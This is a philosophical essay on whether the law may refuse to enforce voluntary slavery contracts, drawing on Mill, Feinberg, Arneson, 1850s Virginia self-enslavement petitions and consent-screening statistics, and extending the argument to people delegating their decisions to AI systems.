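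If the later refusal counts instead, enforcing the contract harms the slave without his consent. But then so does enforcing a loan against a borrower who has come to regret it. As Arneson points out, a debt does not become void because the borrower later thinks it was unwise. A defender of the revised principle therefore has to explain why a change of mind cancels consent to slavery but not consent to a loan. He could appeal, as Ten does, to how complete and permanent slavery is, but that reason does not depend on any defect in the original consent.

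### Hard bargains

Arneson himself justifies the ban by pointing to unequal bargaining power, which slavery contracts share with usury, or lending at extortionate interest. Feinberg illustrates the argument with a famine in which a starving man can buy a loaf of bread only at a ruinous price. The man wants to avoid both starvation and the loss of his savings. If the state caps the price, it helps him do both, so it is not replacing his wishes with those of some imaginary, more rational person.

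By the same reasoning, a man who sells himself for food wants both to eat and to remain free. If nobody can buy him, someone who needs his labour will have to offer him wages. Mill's principle allows such a law because it protects him from someone exploiting his weakness. Arneson writes that this reasoning is "sufficiently realistic" to justify whatever laws against slavery contracts and usury are justifiable.

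The argument works only if the stronger party will still make a deal on better terms. If the buyer wants slaves and not employees, the ban leaves the starving man free but still hungry. A price cap has the same weakness, since the baker may decide not to sell.

Feinberg thinks the argument could even justify punishing people who advertise slavery positions or recruit among the desperate, though he doubts that it fits the modern United States. Historical evidence gives Arneson more support. Pérez Salazar recounts that in the ancient world some free people sold themselves, poor fathers sold their children, and debtors who could not pay could become slaves. Buyers who want cheap labour have little reason to pay millions for it. Arneson's argument probably covers most of the people a real market in slavery contracts would attract, but not someone like the benevolent seller.

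### When consent is beyond doubt

Suppose the seller is sane, well informed and comfortably off, and nobody doubts his consent. The buyer does not exploit a desperate need or wrong him by accepting the bargain. Hodson can still say that the state has no duty to enforce the contract. But if the state enforces almost every other contract and refuses to enforce this one because it is bad for the seller, the state is overruling him for his own good.

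Mill's stated reason therefore contradicts an absolute ban on paternalism, because the seller knows he will lose his future liberty and accepts this. A defender of Mill could reply that a principle of liberty gives no reason to support giving up liberty, which is close to how Hudlin reads the passage. That would explain why the seller cannot demand enforcement in the name of liberty, but not why his expressed desire, which is normally enough for a contract, is not enough here.

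The ban can still be consistent with the principle, because the principle excludes only certain reasons for restricting people. In the *Principles*, Mill says that courts refuse to enforce some engagements for reasons connected with the promiser's interest "or with the general policy of the state", and he gives slavery as an example. Pérez Salazar observes that the second kind of reason need not be paternalistic. Feinberg gives a reason of this kind in his argument about manhunts for runaways. It could justify refusing even a perfectly willing seller if the harm to others is serious enough.

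### Arneson changes his mind

In 1980 Arneson defended something close to hard anti-paternalism, the view that others must not interfere with a competent adult's uncoerced self-regarding choices, even ill-informed or ill-considered ones. By 2005 he was defending hard paternalism. In a note to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he says he had argued for the earlier position "not very consistently or successfully".

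Arneson now argues that soft paternalists like Feinberg face two groups of opponents. One group is the hard anti-paternalists, who take personal sovereignty more seriously than Feinberg does. Feinberg models a person's sovereignty on a nation's, but a nation may govern itself according to delusions. Nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop its government from adopting policies based on demonstrably false theories without violating Mexico's sovereignty. If sovereignty protects a country's foolish and ignorant choices, it is unclear why it should protect a person's choices only when they are voluntary enough.

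Feinberg might object that hard anti-paternalism lets people ruin themselves for nothing, but his own view also allows this if their choice is voluntary enough.

Hard paternalists, on the other side, care about how well a person's life goes. Feinberg tells them that a person's right to run his own life matters more than his welfare. But Arneson says that Feinberg has already qualified that right and so is defending only "personal sovereignty lite". Feinberg must therefore give enormous importance to the difference between a choice that is just voluntary enough and one that falls slightly short. Arneson thinks this makes "a fetish of voluntary choice". A lucky person can have a splendid life without ever choosing very carefully, and a series of fully voluntary choices can all end in disaster through bad luck.

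A soft paternalist can reply that consent already matters this much elsewhere. It can distinguish surgery from assault, or a gift from a theft, even though people consent with varying degrees of understanding. Arneson is right that this does not make voluntary choice a reliable guide to a good life, but Feinberg never said it was. He thinks people are entitled to decide for themselves even when they decide badly.

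Arneson's objection to absolute rights is harder to answer. Any right covers trivial cases as well as important ones, as when the right not to be robbed protects a spare shirt button. Arneson thinks one should infringe a right if respecting it would have terrible consequences and infringing it would do little damage to the interest it protects. Refusing to enforce a contract is a mild restriction, and a lifetime of slavery is a terrible prospect, so this argument supports the ban. Mill's exception would then be sensible, and the mistake would be to call the right absolute.

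Arneson adds that a rule against paternalism favours people who are good at making choices, and he calls anti-paternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". A shrewd seller might insist on ten million dollars and a kind master, while a poor judge of people might sell himself to a cruel one for a few months' rent. Both choices might be voluntary enough to meet Feinberg's standard, but the second man is probably worse off to begin with and has more to gain from a law that allows neither sale.

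Arneson's main example is a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. The man is sane and knows he would get over it. Feinberg must say that the man has a right to die and that the criminal law should not stop others from helping him. Arneson thinks this conclusion is badly wrong. He proposes that everyone has a duty to make something worthwhile of his life, and that coercion may be justified against someone who flagrantly fails to do so.

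Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, accepts that this proposal fits our intuitions about such cases. But he argues that it depends on an "ideal-regarding" view of people's interests, in which an ideal of how they should live helps determine what is good for them. Edmundson thinks this drawback may be worth accepting, though Feinberg thought it serious enough to be a powerful argument against paternalism.

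The duty Arneson describes would count against a man who threw away his liberty on a whim, but not clearly against the benevolent seller, because a person can fulfil it by doing good for others instead of for himself. Arneson also says that reasonable paternalist laws should leave people free to make sacrifices that do more good for others than harm to themselves. If ten million dollars for medical research would do that much good, even Arneson's hard paternalism gives the courts no obvious reason to protect the seller from his own choice.

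## Can consent to slavery be tested, or must it be refused outright?

A soft paternalist refuses the benevolent seller because courts cannot reliably tell him apart from people who do not truly consent. If they could, a soft paternalist would have to let him sell himself or find a reason to stop him that is unrelated to his consent. The argument therefore depends on how well courts can test consent, which is partly a question of fact.

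### A presumption that no evidence can overturn

Feinberg seems to hold two incompatible views about the presumption of nonvoluntariness. In *Harm to Self*, he says it must be rebuttable in principle, which is why John Doe gets a hearing about his hand. He even allows that for any kind of action, there may be a calm, competent and fully informed adult who would choose it. But in *Personal Sovereignty and Its Boundaries*, he lets the state treat the presumption as conclusive in the case of slavery, so nothing the seller could prove about himself would make any difference.

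A court accepts a rebuttable presumption until someone produces evidence against it, but it must accept a conclusive presumption whatever the evidence. Suppose a law says that courts must conclusively presume that nobody under eighteen can consent to a tattoo. If a mature girl of seventeen proved that she understood tattoos perfectly, her proof would make no difference, because the law is really a rule about age. Similarly, a court that conclusively presumes that everyone who sells himself into slavery does so nonvoluntarily is applying a rule that nobody may bind himself to slavery, without finding out anything about the person's choice.

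A critic could say that Feinberg has therefore adopted a hard ban under another name, since the benevolent seller's choice is voluntary and nobody checks whether it is.

The critic is right that this seller is refused, but wrong about the reason. A hard paternalist refuses him because slavery would be bad for him, whereas Feinberg refuses him because courts that accepted his contract would also end up enforcing contracts against people who never truly consented. Similarly, a town's ban on bonfires during a drought stops even a careful fireman who could light one safely, though the ban is not for his own good.

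One can also reconcile Feinberg's two statements by saying that the seller cannot rebut the presumption in his own case, but a legislature could abandon it if someone developed an accurate enough test. One could then check whether a supporter of the ban is really a soft paternalist by asking what he would do if such a test existed. If he would still refuse every contract, doubts about consent are not his real reason, or at least not his only one. Feinberg recommends the conclusive presumption only as "the least risky course".

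Hard paternalism could still return through an exception to Feinberg's rule against judging whether a person's goal is worth the danger. He allows officials to become suspicious if someone's preferences seem "so bizarre" that they suggest insanity, and many officials would think this of anyone who wanted to be a slave. Unless they also need other evidence of insanity, the exception would let them reject every applicant solely for wanting to be a slave.

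### How accurate would a test have to be?

A test of consent would need to be very accurate. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to become slaves and only 50 of them truly consent. A panel interviews them all and passes 90 per cent of those who truly consent and 5 per cent of the rest, so it approves 45 people rightly and about 48 wrongly. The panel makes the right decision about nearly 95 per cent of the applicants, yet more than half of the people it sends into slavery have not truly consented.

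People who do not truly consent outnumber those who do by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate in judging them produces many mistakes.

Compared with a ban, the panel spares 45 people a wrongful refusal but wrongly approves about 48 others. By Feinberg's hundred-to-one ratio, those approvals are as bad as about 4,800 wrongful refusals. Testing would be better than a ban only if the panel wrongly approved fewer than roughly one in 2,100 of the people who do not truly consent.

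The result depends on how many applicants truly consent. If half do, the same panel approves 450 people rightly and 25 wrongly. A ban is still better by Feinberg's ratio, since 25 wrongful approvals count as much as 2,500 wrongful refusals. But testing would now be no worse than a ban if the panel wrongly approved at most 0.9 per cent of those who do not truly consent, about nineteen times the previous limit. If 900 of the 1,000 truly consent, testing is better than a ban even with the 5 per cent error rate.

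| Applicants who truly consent | Rightly approved | Wrongly approved | Testing beats a ban if the wrongful pass rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 45 | about 48 | about 0.05% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 25 | 0.9% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 810 | 5 | 8.1% |

In general, let *p* be the share of applicants who truly consent, *s* the share of those the panel passes, and *f* the share of the others it wrongly passes. By Feinberg's ratio, testing is better than a ban when *ps* is greater than 100(1 − *p*)*f*. With the panel in the example, testing would be better only if more than about 85 per cent of applicants truly consented.

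A lower ratio than a hundred to one could reverse the result. If one wrongful enslavement is as bad as ten wrongful refusals, and half the applicants truly consent, the panel's 25 wrongful enslavements are as bad as 250 wrongful refusals. The panel avoids 450 wrongful refusals, so testing would be better than a ban. Someone could therefore accept Feinberg's reasoning, agree with him on the facts, and still reject the ban.

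The state could also test people more than once. Suppose an applicant has to satisfy three panels, each as accurate as the first, and the panels' mistakes are independent. Of the 950 people who do not truly consent, about 0.1 would pass all three on average, as would 36 of the 50 who do. This would easily satisfy Feinberg's ratio, even though a single panel is far too inaccurate to do so.

But the panels' mistakes would probably not be independent. A man whose creditor has threatened his children will be just as frightened at the third interview as at the first, and he will have had more practice at hiding it. Repeated interviews are better at catching an applicant who was drunk or in a passing mood, but a waiting period would catch him too.

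Researchers would struggle to show that any test was good enough. To be reasonably confident that a panel wrongly passes fewer than 0.05 per cent of people who do not truly consent, they would have to try it on about 6,000 such people without it wrongly passing any of them. They would also need a better method than the panel's to know that none of the 6,000 truly consented, and the courts could then use that method instead.

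### Virginia's court examinations

Some American states screened people who asked to become slaves. A Virginia law passed in February 1856, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT providing for the voluntary enslavement of the free negroes*, allowed free Black men of at least 21 and women of at least 18 to choose an owner. An applicant had to sign a petition in front of two witnesses. The clerk posted a notice at the courthouse door for a month, and the court then examined the applicant and the proposed owner separately. The state's attorney attended to make sure the applicant suffered "no injustice". The court could grant the petition if it found no fraud, collusion or other good reason to refuse. The owner then had to pay the court half the applicant's value as a slave.

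The law included a private interview and most of the precautions that Mill recommended for contracts three years later. In 1861 the legislature added a more direct test of consent. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT for the Voluntary Enslavement of Free Negroes*, the court now had to examine the applicant personally and be satisfied that he "fully understands the nature and object of the proceedings" and was acting freely. The same act removed the owner's payment to the court and gave the owner control of the applicant's free children until they grew up.

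Neither act required the court to ask what would happen to the applicant if he stayed free. Under a law of 1806, people freed from slavery had to leave Virginia within a year unless they got permission to stay. According to the Library of Virginia, the government could sell anyone who stayed longer. Many of these people had spouses or children who were still enslaved and could not go with them.

The Library of Virginia describes three men, Jeptha, Thaddeus and Timothy Chapman, who became free under a slaveholder's will when Timothy turned 21 on Christmas Day 1857. They petitioned to belong to the slaveholder's executor, Nathaniel Tatum, because they were unwilling to leave the state. In March 1859 each man signed a new petition, saying that he might have signed the earlier one "when he did not understand matters as well as now" and that he would rather belong to Nathaniel Wayland. The authorities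 granted the request. The men were able to correct a mistake about which owner they wanted, but they were still subject to the law that had made them look for one.

Between 1856 and the Civil War, seven states passed laws permitting voluntary enslavement. In *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests*, the historian Emily West (2020) found just 143 petitions for enslavement across the South, where about a quarter of a million free Black people lived in 1860. West thinks most petitioners were poor and wanted only to stay at home with their families.

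One of West's examples is Walker Fitch, a young labourer who petitioned the Virginia legislature in 1861, saying he was "weary of freedom". He asked to belong to Michael Harman, who already owned Fitch's wife and children and had employed him for several years. The whole petition is in Harman's handwriting, so Harman may have wanted a valuable slave for nothing. But West points out that Fitch may have had good reasons too. His work would hardly have changed, and he could have spent every night with his wife.

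In Arkansas, the threat came from the state. An 1859 law barred free Black people from living there after the start of 1860. West describes how a sheriff arrested Robert Deam, a 55-year-old man, for staying. Deam, who had lived with Thomas Yell's family for at least ten years, then appeared in open court and "selected" Yell as his owner. A judge could have established beyond doubt that Deam understood slavery and preferred it to leaving, but his choice would still not have been free.

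Historians disagree about how much coercion these laws allowed. Maris-Wolf (2011), in *Liberty, Bondage, and the Pursuit of Happiness*, studied more than 110 people who tried to enslave themselves in Virginia. He argues that the safeguards in the 1856 law prevented slaveholders and the state from forcing anyone into slavery. If anything, he argues, the state tried to prevent self-enslavement. But he also thinks the law gave people an alternative to expulsion and separation from their families. Both claims could be true if the courts stopped individual slaveholders from bullying applicants but took the expulsion law for granted.

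The threat of expulsion was more serious in some places than in others. Maris-Wolf says that Virginia enforced its law only sporadically. Marks (2013), in *Legislating Proslavery Ideology*, finds that the expulsion law in Texas was largely inoperative, partly because white neighbours petitioned on behalf of free Black people they knew, and that people there rarely used the self-enslavement law. This makes it harder to know how much pressure any particular applicant was under, since applicants might reasonably have feared a law that had never been used against them.

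Whether these petitioners count as having consented depends on what we compare their situation with. If we take the expulsion law as given, Fitch and the Chapmans may have made sensible, voluntary choices. By the standard of ordinary, unrestricted life, which Feinberg thinks courts normally apply, hardly any of the petitioners who feared expulsion truly consented. Yet a court that looked only for fraud and misunderstanding could have approved all of them, whereas the panel in the invented example wrongly approved 5 per cent of people who had not truly consented.

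The petitions also raise a problem for the ban. Feinberg's ratio counts a wrongful refusal as a fairly small wrong and leaves out rightful refusals. That makes sense if the applicant can go home and carry on as before, but the Chapmans could not. If a court had refused them because they were acting under pressure, they would still have had to leave Virginia or risk being sold. Repealing the expulsion law would have removed that pressure, but refusing their petitions would only have taken away one of their ways of coping with it.

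Even in a slave state, judges could doubt whether private sales were safe. In *Westbrook v. Mitchell* (1859), the Texas Supreme Court heard a claim from a man who said that a free Black man had sold himself to him four years earlier. The buyer wanted the man as his slave, or else $2,500. Justice Bell refused, partly because no earlier court had recognised this way of becoming a slave, and added that recognising such sales would make it "impossible to prevent frauds". Feinberg gives much the same reason for his conclusive presumption. But Bell accepted slavery by consent under the Texas law of 1858, which had a court examine each case. He also worried about free Black people living in Texas under the nominal protection of "designing men", a concern unrelated to protecting the seller.

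### What modern screening can detect

Modern medicine offers better evidence on screening consent, because doctors often have to decide whether someone truly consents to something grave and irreversible. In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed interview guides and other instruments that assess whether a patient is capable of consenting to treatment, to see whether doctors could also use them when someone asks for help with suicide.

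Kupsch and colleagues found 23 instruments for assessing decision-making capacity. Most test whether the patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to him, reason about his options, and express a choice. The researchers analysed five in detail and concluded that none was suitable for decisions about assisted suicide without changes, largely because the instruments assume that the person is ill and choosing a treatment.

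As the review describes them, only two of the five tools cover pressure from other people. One, an interview for psychiatric patients considering electroconvulsive therapy, covers whether they feel coerced. The other, a Swiss form called the U-Doc, covers internal and external pressure and includes a reminder for assessors to reflect on their own biases. The MacArthur tool, which researchers have used with various groups of patients, covers only the four abilities.

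Walker Fitch could probably have passed a test of those four abilities. He knew what slavery was because his wife and children were slaves, and he could weigh it against living apart from them. But a person can be capable of making a decision and still make it under threat. The Virginia courts also faced this difficulty, and a better test of the applicant's mind would not have solved it.

The review also gives little reason to trust the instruments' accuracy. Most developers reported how often assessors agreed, but two assessors can agree because both missed the same thing. Researchers often checked accuracy by comparing an instrument with expert opinion or with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of mental functioning that critics consider unsuitable for this purpose. These studies therefore don't provide a wrongful pass rate that can be used in the calculation above.

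The people who screen requests may also have views about the choice itself. In New Zealand, two medical practitioners independently assess everyone who asks for an assisted death, and a psychiatrist is involved only if one of them doubts the person's competence. Dehkhoda, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Early experiences of the End of Life Choice Act 2019*, interviewed 22 practitioners who had taken part in about 230 assessments during the law's first year. They generally thought the criteria too strict, and many complained about the paperwork. Several had taken up the work because they strongly believed that people should have this choice.

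These practitioners may well have been right about the criteria. But the interviews recorded their impressions and did not check their decisions, so we can't tell from them how often a practitioner missed a patient whose family was pressing him to die. The interviews do suggest a problem for slavery panels, since the people most willing to sit on one might be those who already thought that selling oneself should be allowed.

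Living organ donation has a procedure designed to detect pressure. In the United Kingdom, the Human Tissue Authority must approve each donation, and its *Policy for the assessment of living organ donation cases* (2024) sets out how it decides. An independent assessor interviews the donor and the recipient, and reports any evidence of duress, coercion or an offer of reward. The donor can also speak freely to someone unconnected with the transplant unit, as *HTA approves 77 living organ donations in January 2026* (2026) explains.

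According to the Human Tissue Authority's *2024/25 review* (2025), the regulator approved 1,115 living donations that year. Losing a kidney is far less serious than becoming a slave, so donation need not meet Feinberg's ratio. If it had to, at most 11 of the 1,115 donors could have acted under pressure. The number of approvals does not show whether the actual figure was above or below that limit.

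Surveys of donors are somewhat reassuring. In the German registry study *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, 1,133 of 1,231 donors, or 92 per cent, said that donating had been their own idea. Only 48 said that the idea came from the recipient. But someone can volunteer because he knows that his family will blame him if he does not. The survey also covered only people who had donated, so it cannot show how many pressured volunteers the hospitals turned away.

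People can also prepare for the interview. The systematic review *Psychological Impact of Living Kidney Donation* reports that some donors planned how to explain their motives, and some withheld information that might have led the transplant team to reject them. They did this because they wanted to donate, so their behaviour is not evidence of coercion. But a person acting under a threat could rehearse his answers in the same way, perhaps with help from whoever was threatening him.

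The British rules also make the assessor's job easier by forbidding any reward for the organ. If a donor wants £50,000 for his kidney, the regulator cannot approve the donation, so the assessor need not decide whether the donor is choosing freely. The system therefore combines a rebuttable test for pressure with a fixed rule against payment. Applied to slavery, the same rule would exclude the benevolent seller, whose only reason for selling himself is the ten million dollars.

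A more generous state could hold hearings only for people like him. It might require applicants to be financially secure, free of debt and advised by their own lawyers, and to have no relatives in the buyer's power. The proportion who truly consented should then be much higher. If it were 90 per cent, the panel in the invented example would be accurate enough to satisfy Feinberg's ratio, and a soft paternalist would have to allow the hearings. But nobody knows what the proportion would be, and a buyer willing to threaten someone might also pay off the victim's debts first so that he qualified.

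This uncertainty justifies refusing slavery contracts for now, given how terrible a mistake would be. But this justification is weaker than it first appears, because it depends on guesses about who would apply and could fail for a carefully chosen group.

### The line between enough and not enough

Arneson's complaint that Feinberg lets too much depend on a tiny difference in voluntariness would still apply even if a panel could measure exactly how voluntary each choice was. Kalle Grill (2010) develops the complaint in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, arguing that the justification for interfering would "jump" at an arbitrary point.

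Grill imagines a person trying to kill herself. Stopping her would interfere with her liberty but save her life, which he assumes is a much stronger reason. If her choice falls just short of the threshold, both reasons count and one clearly ought to stop her. If she learns one more small fact and her choice crosses the threshold, her own good no longer counts as a reason, and stopping her becomes clearly wrong. Grill finds it hard even to comprehend how such a small change could make such a large difference.

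He accepts some thresholds. We walk across a bridge if it is safe enough and take a long detour if it isn't, even though safety is a matter of degree. He objects to Feinberg's theory because it makes an important reason disappear, when a theory without a threshold could weigh that reason against the person's liberty.

Feinberg answers that the law constantly has to draw lines on a continuum. A court must find a will, a confession or a contract either voluntary or not, although the pressures and confusions that affect people vary by degree. This explains why a court needs a line, but it doesn't show that there is a moral difference between two people on either side of it.

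A better reply is available when the court is unsure whether a seller truly consents. By Feinberg's ratio, it should approve him only if it is more than about 99 per cent sure that he does. Close to that threshold, the right decision is only slightly better than the alternative, whether the court should approve or refuse. The strength of the reasons therefore changes gradually even though the decision changes suddenly, as with Grill's bridge.

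This reply does not work if the court knows everything about the seller and the only question is whether his choice is voluntary enough. Grill suggests that anti-paternalists could, in such cases, give more weight to a person's own good the less voluntary his choice is. A slightly confused seller's welfare would then count slightly, and the jump would disappear. Grill still thinks anti-paternalism fails for other reasons, but he recommends this change to anti-paternalists.

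A soft paternalist can accept this suggestion, but almost no choice is perfectly voluntary, so a person's own good would nearly always count for something. With a harm as great as slavery, even a small weight might be decisive. A court could then refuse the benevolent seller because he had a slight headache when he signed, an excuse that Feinberg's standard of "voluntary enough" rules out.

If the law refuses every slavery contract, it doesn't have to decide which sellers chose voluntarily enough. It must still distinguish slavery from other long commitments, such as a contract for thirty years' service with no right to resign. Any exact limit on years would be somewhat arbitrary, as would a threshold for voluntariness. But a legislature can publish the limit in advance so that people can plan around it, whereas a seller could not know beforehand how voluntary a panel would judge his choice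 to be.

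## Could tested consent license handing decisions to AI?

An AI system can manage a person's diary, draft her messages, advise her about her marriage and invest her savings. If she hands over enough of her decisions, she may come to resemble someone who has sold himself into slavery, even though nobody owns her. This raises the question of whether a test of consent too unreliable for slavery contracts could be reliable enough for handing decisions to AI.

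### Writers who compare reliance on AI to slavery

The technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green makes the comparison most directly in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025). He fears that people who use AI for everything will become "enslaved masters", who choose their own goals but cannot achieve any of them without help. He says choosing such a life is "not truly voluntary in the sense of informed consent". Green thinks that if we see someone trying to sell himself into slavery, perhaps without realising it, we owe it to him and to ourselves to stop him.

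The remark about informed consent is soft-paternalist, since it gives no reason to stop a person who knows exactly what she is doing. But Green also argues that such a life would lack dignity, and that objection applies even to a fully informed choice. He doesn't say which reason would decide the case of someone who had passed a test of consent.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a future AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. It decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and they become its "happy slaves". He compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well. Krook holds that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, so he would presumably object even if everyone had consented. In support, he notes that American slaveholders defended slavery by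 saying their slaves were happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, rejected the claim. But those slaves had not chosen slavery and could not leave it, so we can infer little from their misery about a volunteer who is free to leave.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* considers a milder system, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a "choice engine". It corrects for a person's biases and steers her towards what she is likely to want, while leaving every option open. The essay warns that the system would be right so often that people would stop wanting to overrule it. Mill would have shared this concern, since he thought people exercise their faculties only by making choices. But he took this as a reason to let people choose, and someone who follows advice has chosen to follow it.

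Philosophers of AI also discuss "willing servitude", but *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) uses the phrase for the reverse case, in which people create AI systems that are content to serve them.

Feinberg never discussed delegation to AI, so applying his sliding standard to it extends his theory. The standard gives different results depending on whether a person hands over a single task, a whole area of her life, or control she can never take back.

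### A task that can be taken back

Suppose Anna asks an AI system to plan her holiday. She can reject the plan, change it or do the job herself. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary only as the possible harm becomes more serious, more likely or harder to reverse, so Anna's request is voluntary enough even if she is tired and in a hurry. She should know that she is dealing with a machine, roughly what it will do, and how to stop it. She can learn this from a short notice, much as a buyer learns from Mill's label that a drug is poisonous. Making her pass an interview first would be like requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, which Mill opposed.

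However, Anna may be able to cancel a task but not undo its results. If the system has already sent her sister an angry message, taking back control will not unsend it. The sliding standard therefore has to apply to particular actions as well as to the whole arrangement.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a similar rule for engineers. In simplified form, a system may carry out an action *a* without asking only if

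Pr(*a* is authorised) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises. For example, the system might order printer paper if it is 80 per cent sure that Anna's instructions cover it, but sell her shares only if it is 99.9 per cent sure.

This rule concerns what Anna's instructions were, whereas Feinberg's concerns how freely she gave them. If her brother threatened her until she told the system to send him money, there could be no doubt about her instructions, but the system would still lack her consent.

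### A standing delegation

Now suppose Anna lets the system manage her savings, choose her medical treatment and answer her husband's messages without asking her each time. She can end the arrangement whenever she likes, but a year of bad decisions could lose her a lot of money, damage her health or end her marriage. Her choice to hand over these decisions should be much more voluntary than her request for a holiday plan.

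A screening procedure would have to check that Anna can understand and weigh what she is agreeing to, and that nobody is pressuring her. For example, her insurer might charge more to customers who refuse AI medical advice, or her husband might have set up the system and be able to read everything she tells it. She should also know which decisions the system will make without her, who profits from them, and who could take over if she stopped using it.

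Anna may be wrong about how much she has handed over. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which a robot's competence was the main reason they trusted it with tasks, and warns that people may delegate because a system seems capable, without attending to what they have agreed to. Anna might trust the system with her savings because it plans good holidays. A screener should therefore ask her to describe the arrangement in her own words, and ask separately about money, health and relationships.

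Anna's approval of each decision is not enough either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If the system picks three investment funds out of forty and Anna chooses one of the three, she has the formal authority but the system has much of the real authority.

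### A transfer that cannot be undone

Finally, suppose Anna wants to put the system in charge of her property, her medical care and where she lives, and to give up any power to reverse the decision. If its control is total, she is in effect making a slavery contract in which the system, or the company that runs it, takes the place of the slaveholder.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about humanity as a whole, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence and temporary delegation are not enough. By the same reasoning, Anna's standing delegation is not slavery, however much she relies on it, as long as she has a realistic way out.

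A screening procedure for such a transfer would have to be about as accurate as one for slavery, and no existing test is known to be that accurate. Feinberg's argument for refusing everyone therefore applies here too, at least for now. Anna would also lose less by being refused than the benevolent seller would, because she can still keep the system in charge for as long as she wants. She loses only the assurance that she can never dismiss it.

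If she wants that assurance because she distrusts herself, a temporary lock may be enough. A gambler could have an AI system block his bets for a year, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. People may also give up particular things permanently. Someone who irrevocably puts part of her money into an AI-managed fund has made a large gift, but she still runs her own life.

Refusing to enforce the agreement may not protect Anna, however. A slaveholder needs the courts to bring back a runaway, so the law can defeat his contract by doing nothing. A system that already holds Anna's passwords and controls her accounts may be able to keep control without a court. To guarantee her a way out, the law might have to make companies return control on request. Hodson defends the ban on slavery contracts by arguing that the state is only declining to help, but that argument would not justify this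 requirement. A soft paternalist could justify it by pointing to the doubts about Anna's consent.

### The case for letting people delegate

If Anna hands over decisions freely, understands what she is doing and can take them back, she is exercising her liberty. The law already lets her follow her doctor's advice without question or leave every financial decision to her husband. If the law stopped her from giving an AI system the same role because she would be better off deciding for herself, that would be hard paternalism, which Mill's principle forbids.

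Neither Mill's objection to slavery nor Dworkin's concern for later choices counts against her arrangement, because she can still leave, and each day she stays is some evidence that it suits her.

Delegation can also give people more control over their lives. *Self++* (2026) describes delegation in which the user sets the goal, approves the plan and can pause or change the task at any time. A man who cannot understand letters from his bank might use such a system to manage his own money for the first time. Arneson complained that anti-paternalism favours good choosers, but bad choosers may benefit most from a good adviser.

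Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's in Charge?* that neither deference nor the loss of a skill is harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose to accept another's authority, and a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars loses little if he has GPS. In their view, the harm depends on whether people end up holding false beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values.

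A bolder defence is that AI would make better decisions than people do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that reliably share our aims. *Live by the Claude Die by the Claude* traces such arguments to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. But if superior judgment were enough to justify control, it would also justify controlling people who had refused. Anna's right to delegate is more secure if it rests on her authority over her own life, which she has whether or not the system is wiser than she is.

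This argument also limits how much screening the state may impose. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) points out that a waiting period delays even people who have already thought carefully. That delay is reasonable before someone hands over her life savings, but not before she asks for help with a letter.

### Dependence without a decision

A slavery contract has a date and a signature, so a court knows which choice to examine, but people may come to rely on AI without making any single choice that a court could examine. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people often come to rely on chatbots for comfort without having looked for it. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, mentions that she is upset with her colleague, and receives a sympathetic reply. She returns the next time she is upset, without ever deciding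 to make the chatbot her confidant.

The largest study of how people hand over their judgment examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, had AI models classify the conversations instead of reading each one themselves. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations showed a user handing over many decisions in different areas of life. Milder problems were more common. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

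Some users asked for word-for-word scripts to send to romantic partners, or for advice on whether to shower or eat first. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Most of them actively sought this guidance, which suggests that they wanted it. But some of those who called Claude "Master" were role-playing, so they may not have actually submitted to it.

In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Typically they had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Regret alone does not make a choice nonvoluntary, since people also regret things they chose with a clear head. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell how a user had come to rely on Claude or whether she had ever decided to.

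A smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), surveyed 114 people repeatedly for more than a year. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their stated motivation for using it fell and both their positive and negative attitudes to it weakened. This looks more like habit than enthusiasm. But the increase was small, and people also depend on electricity without feeling much about it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults named constant use, efficiency and delegation as causes of dependence. One described "deciding to save time" by letting a chatbot do the research, so even a habit can consist of many small, voluntary choices.

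Gradual dependence therefore doesn't show that consent is missing, but it leaves a screener with no single choice to test. One solution is to create points at which users can choose. Shi and colleagues would have companies warn new users that conversations may turn emotional and may weaken their preference for human support, and notify them when a conversation does turn emotional. A standing delegation like Anna's could lapse every year unless she renewed it, much as Humboldt wanted contracts for personal service to lapse.

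The reminders would have to be infrequent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests for approval may start to grant them without checking properly. If Anna clicks "renew" every morning without reading, her consent is worth less than if she reviews the arrangement properly once a year.

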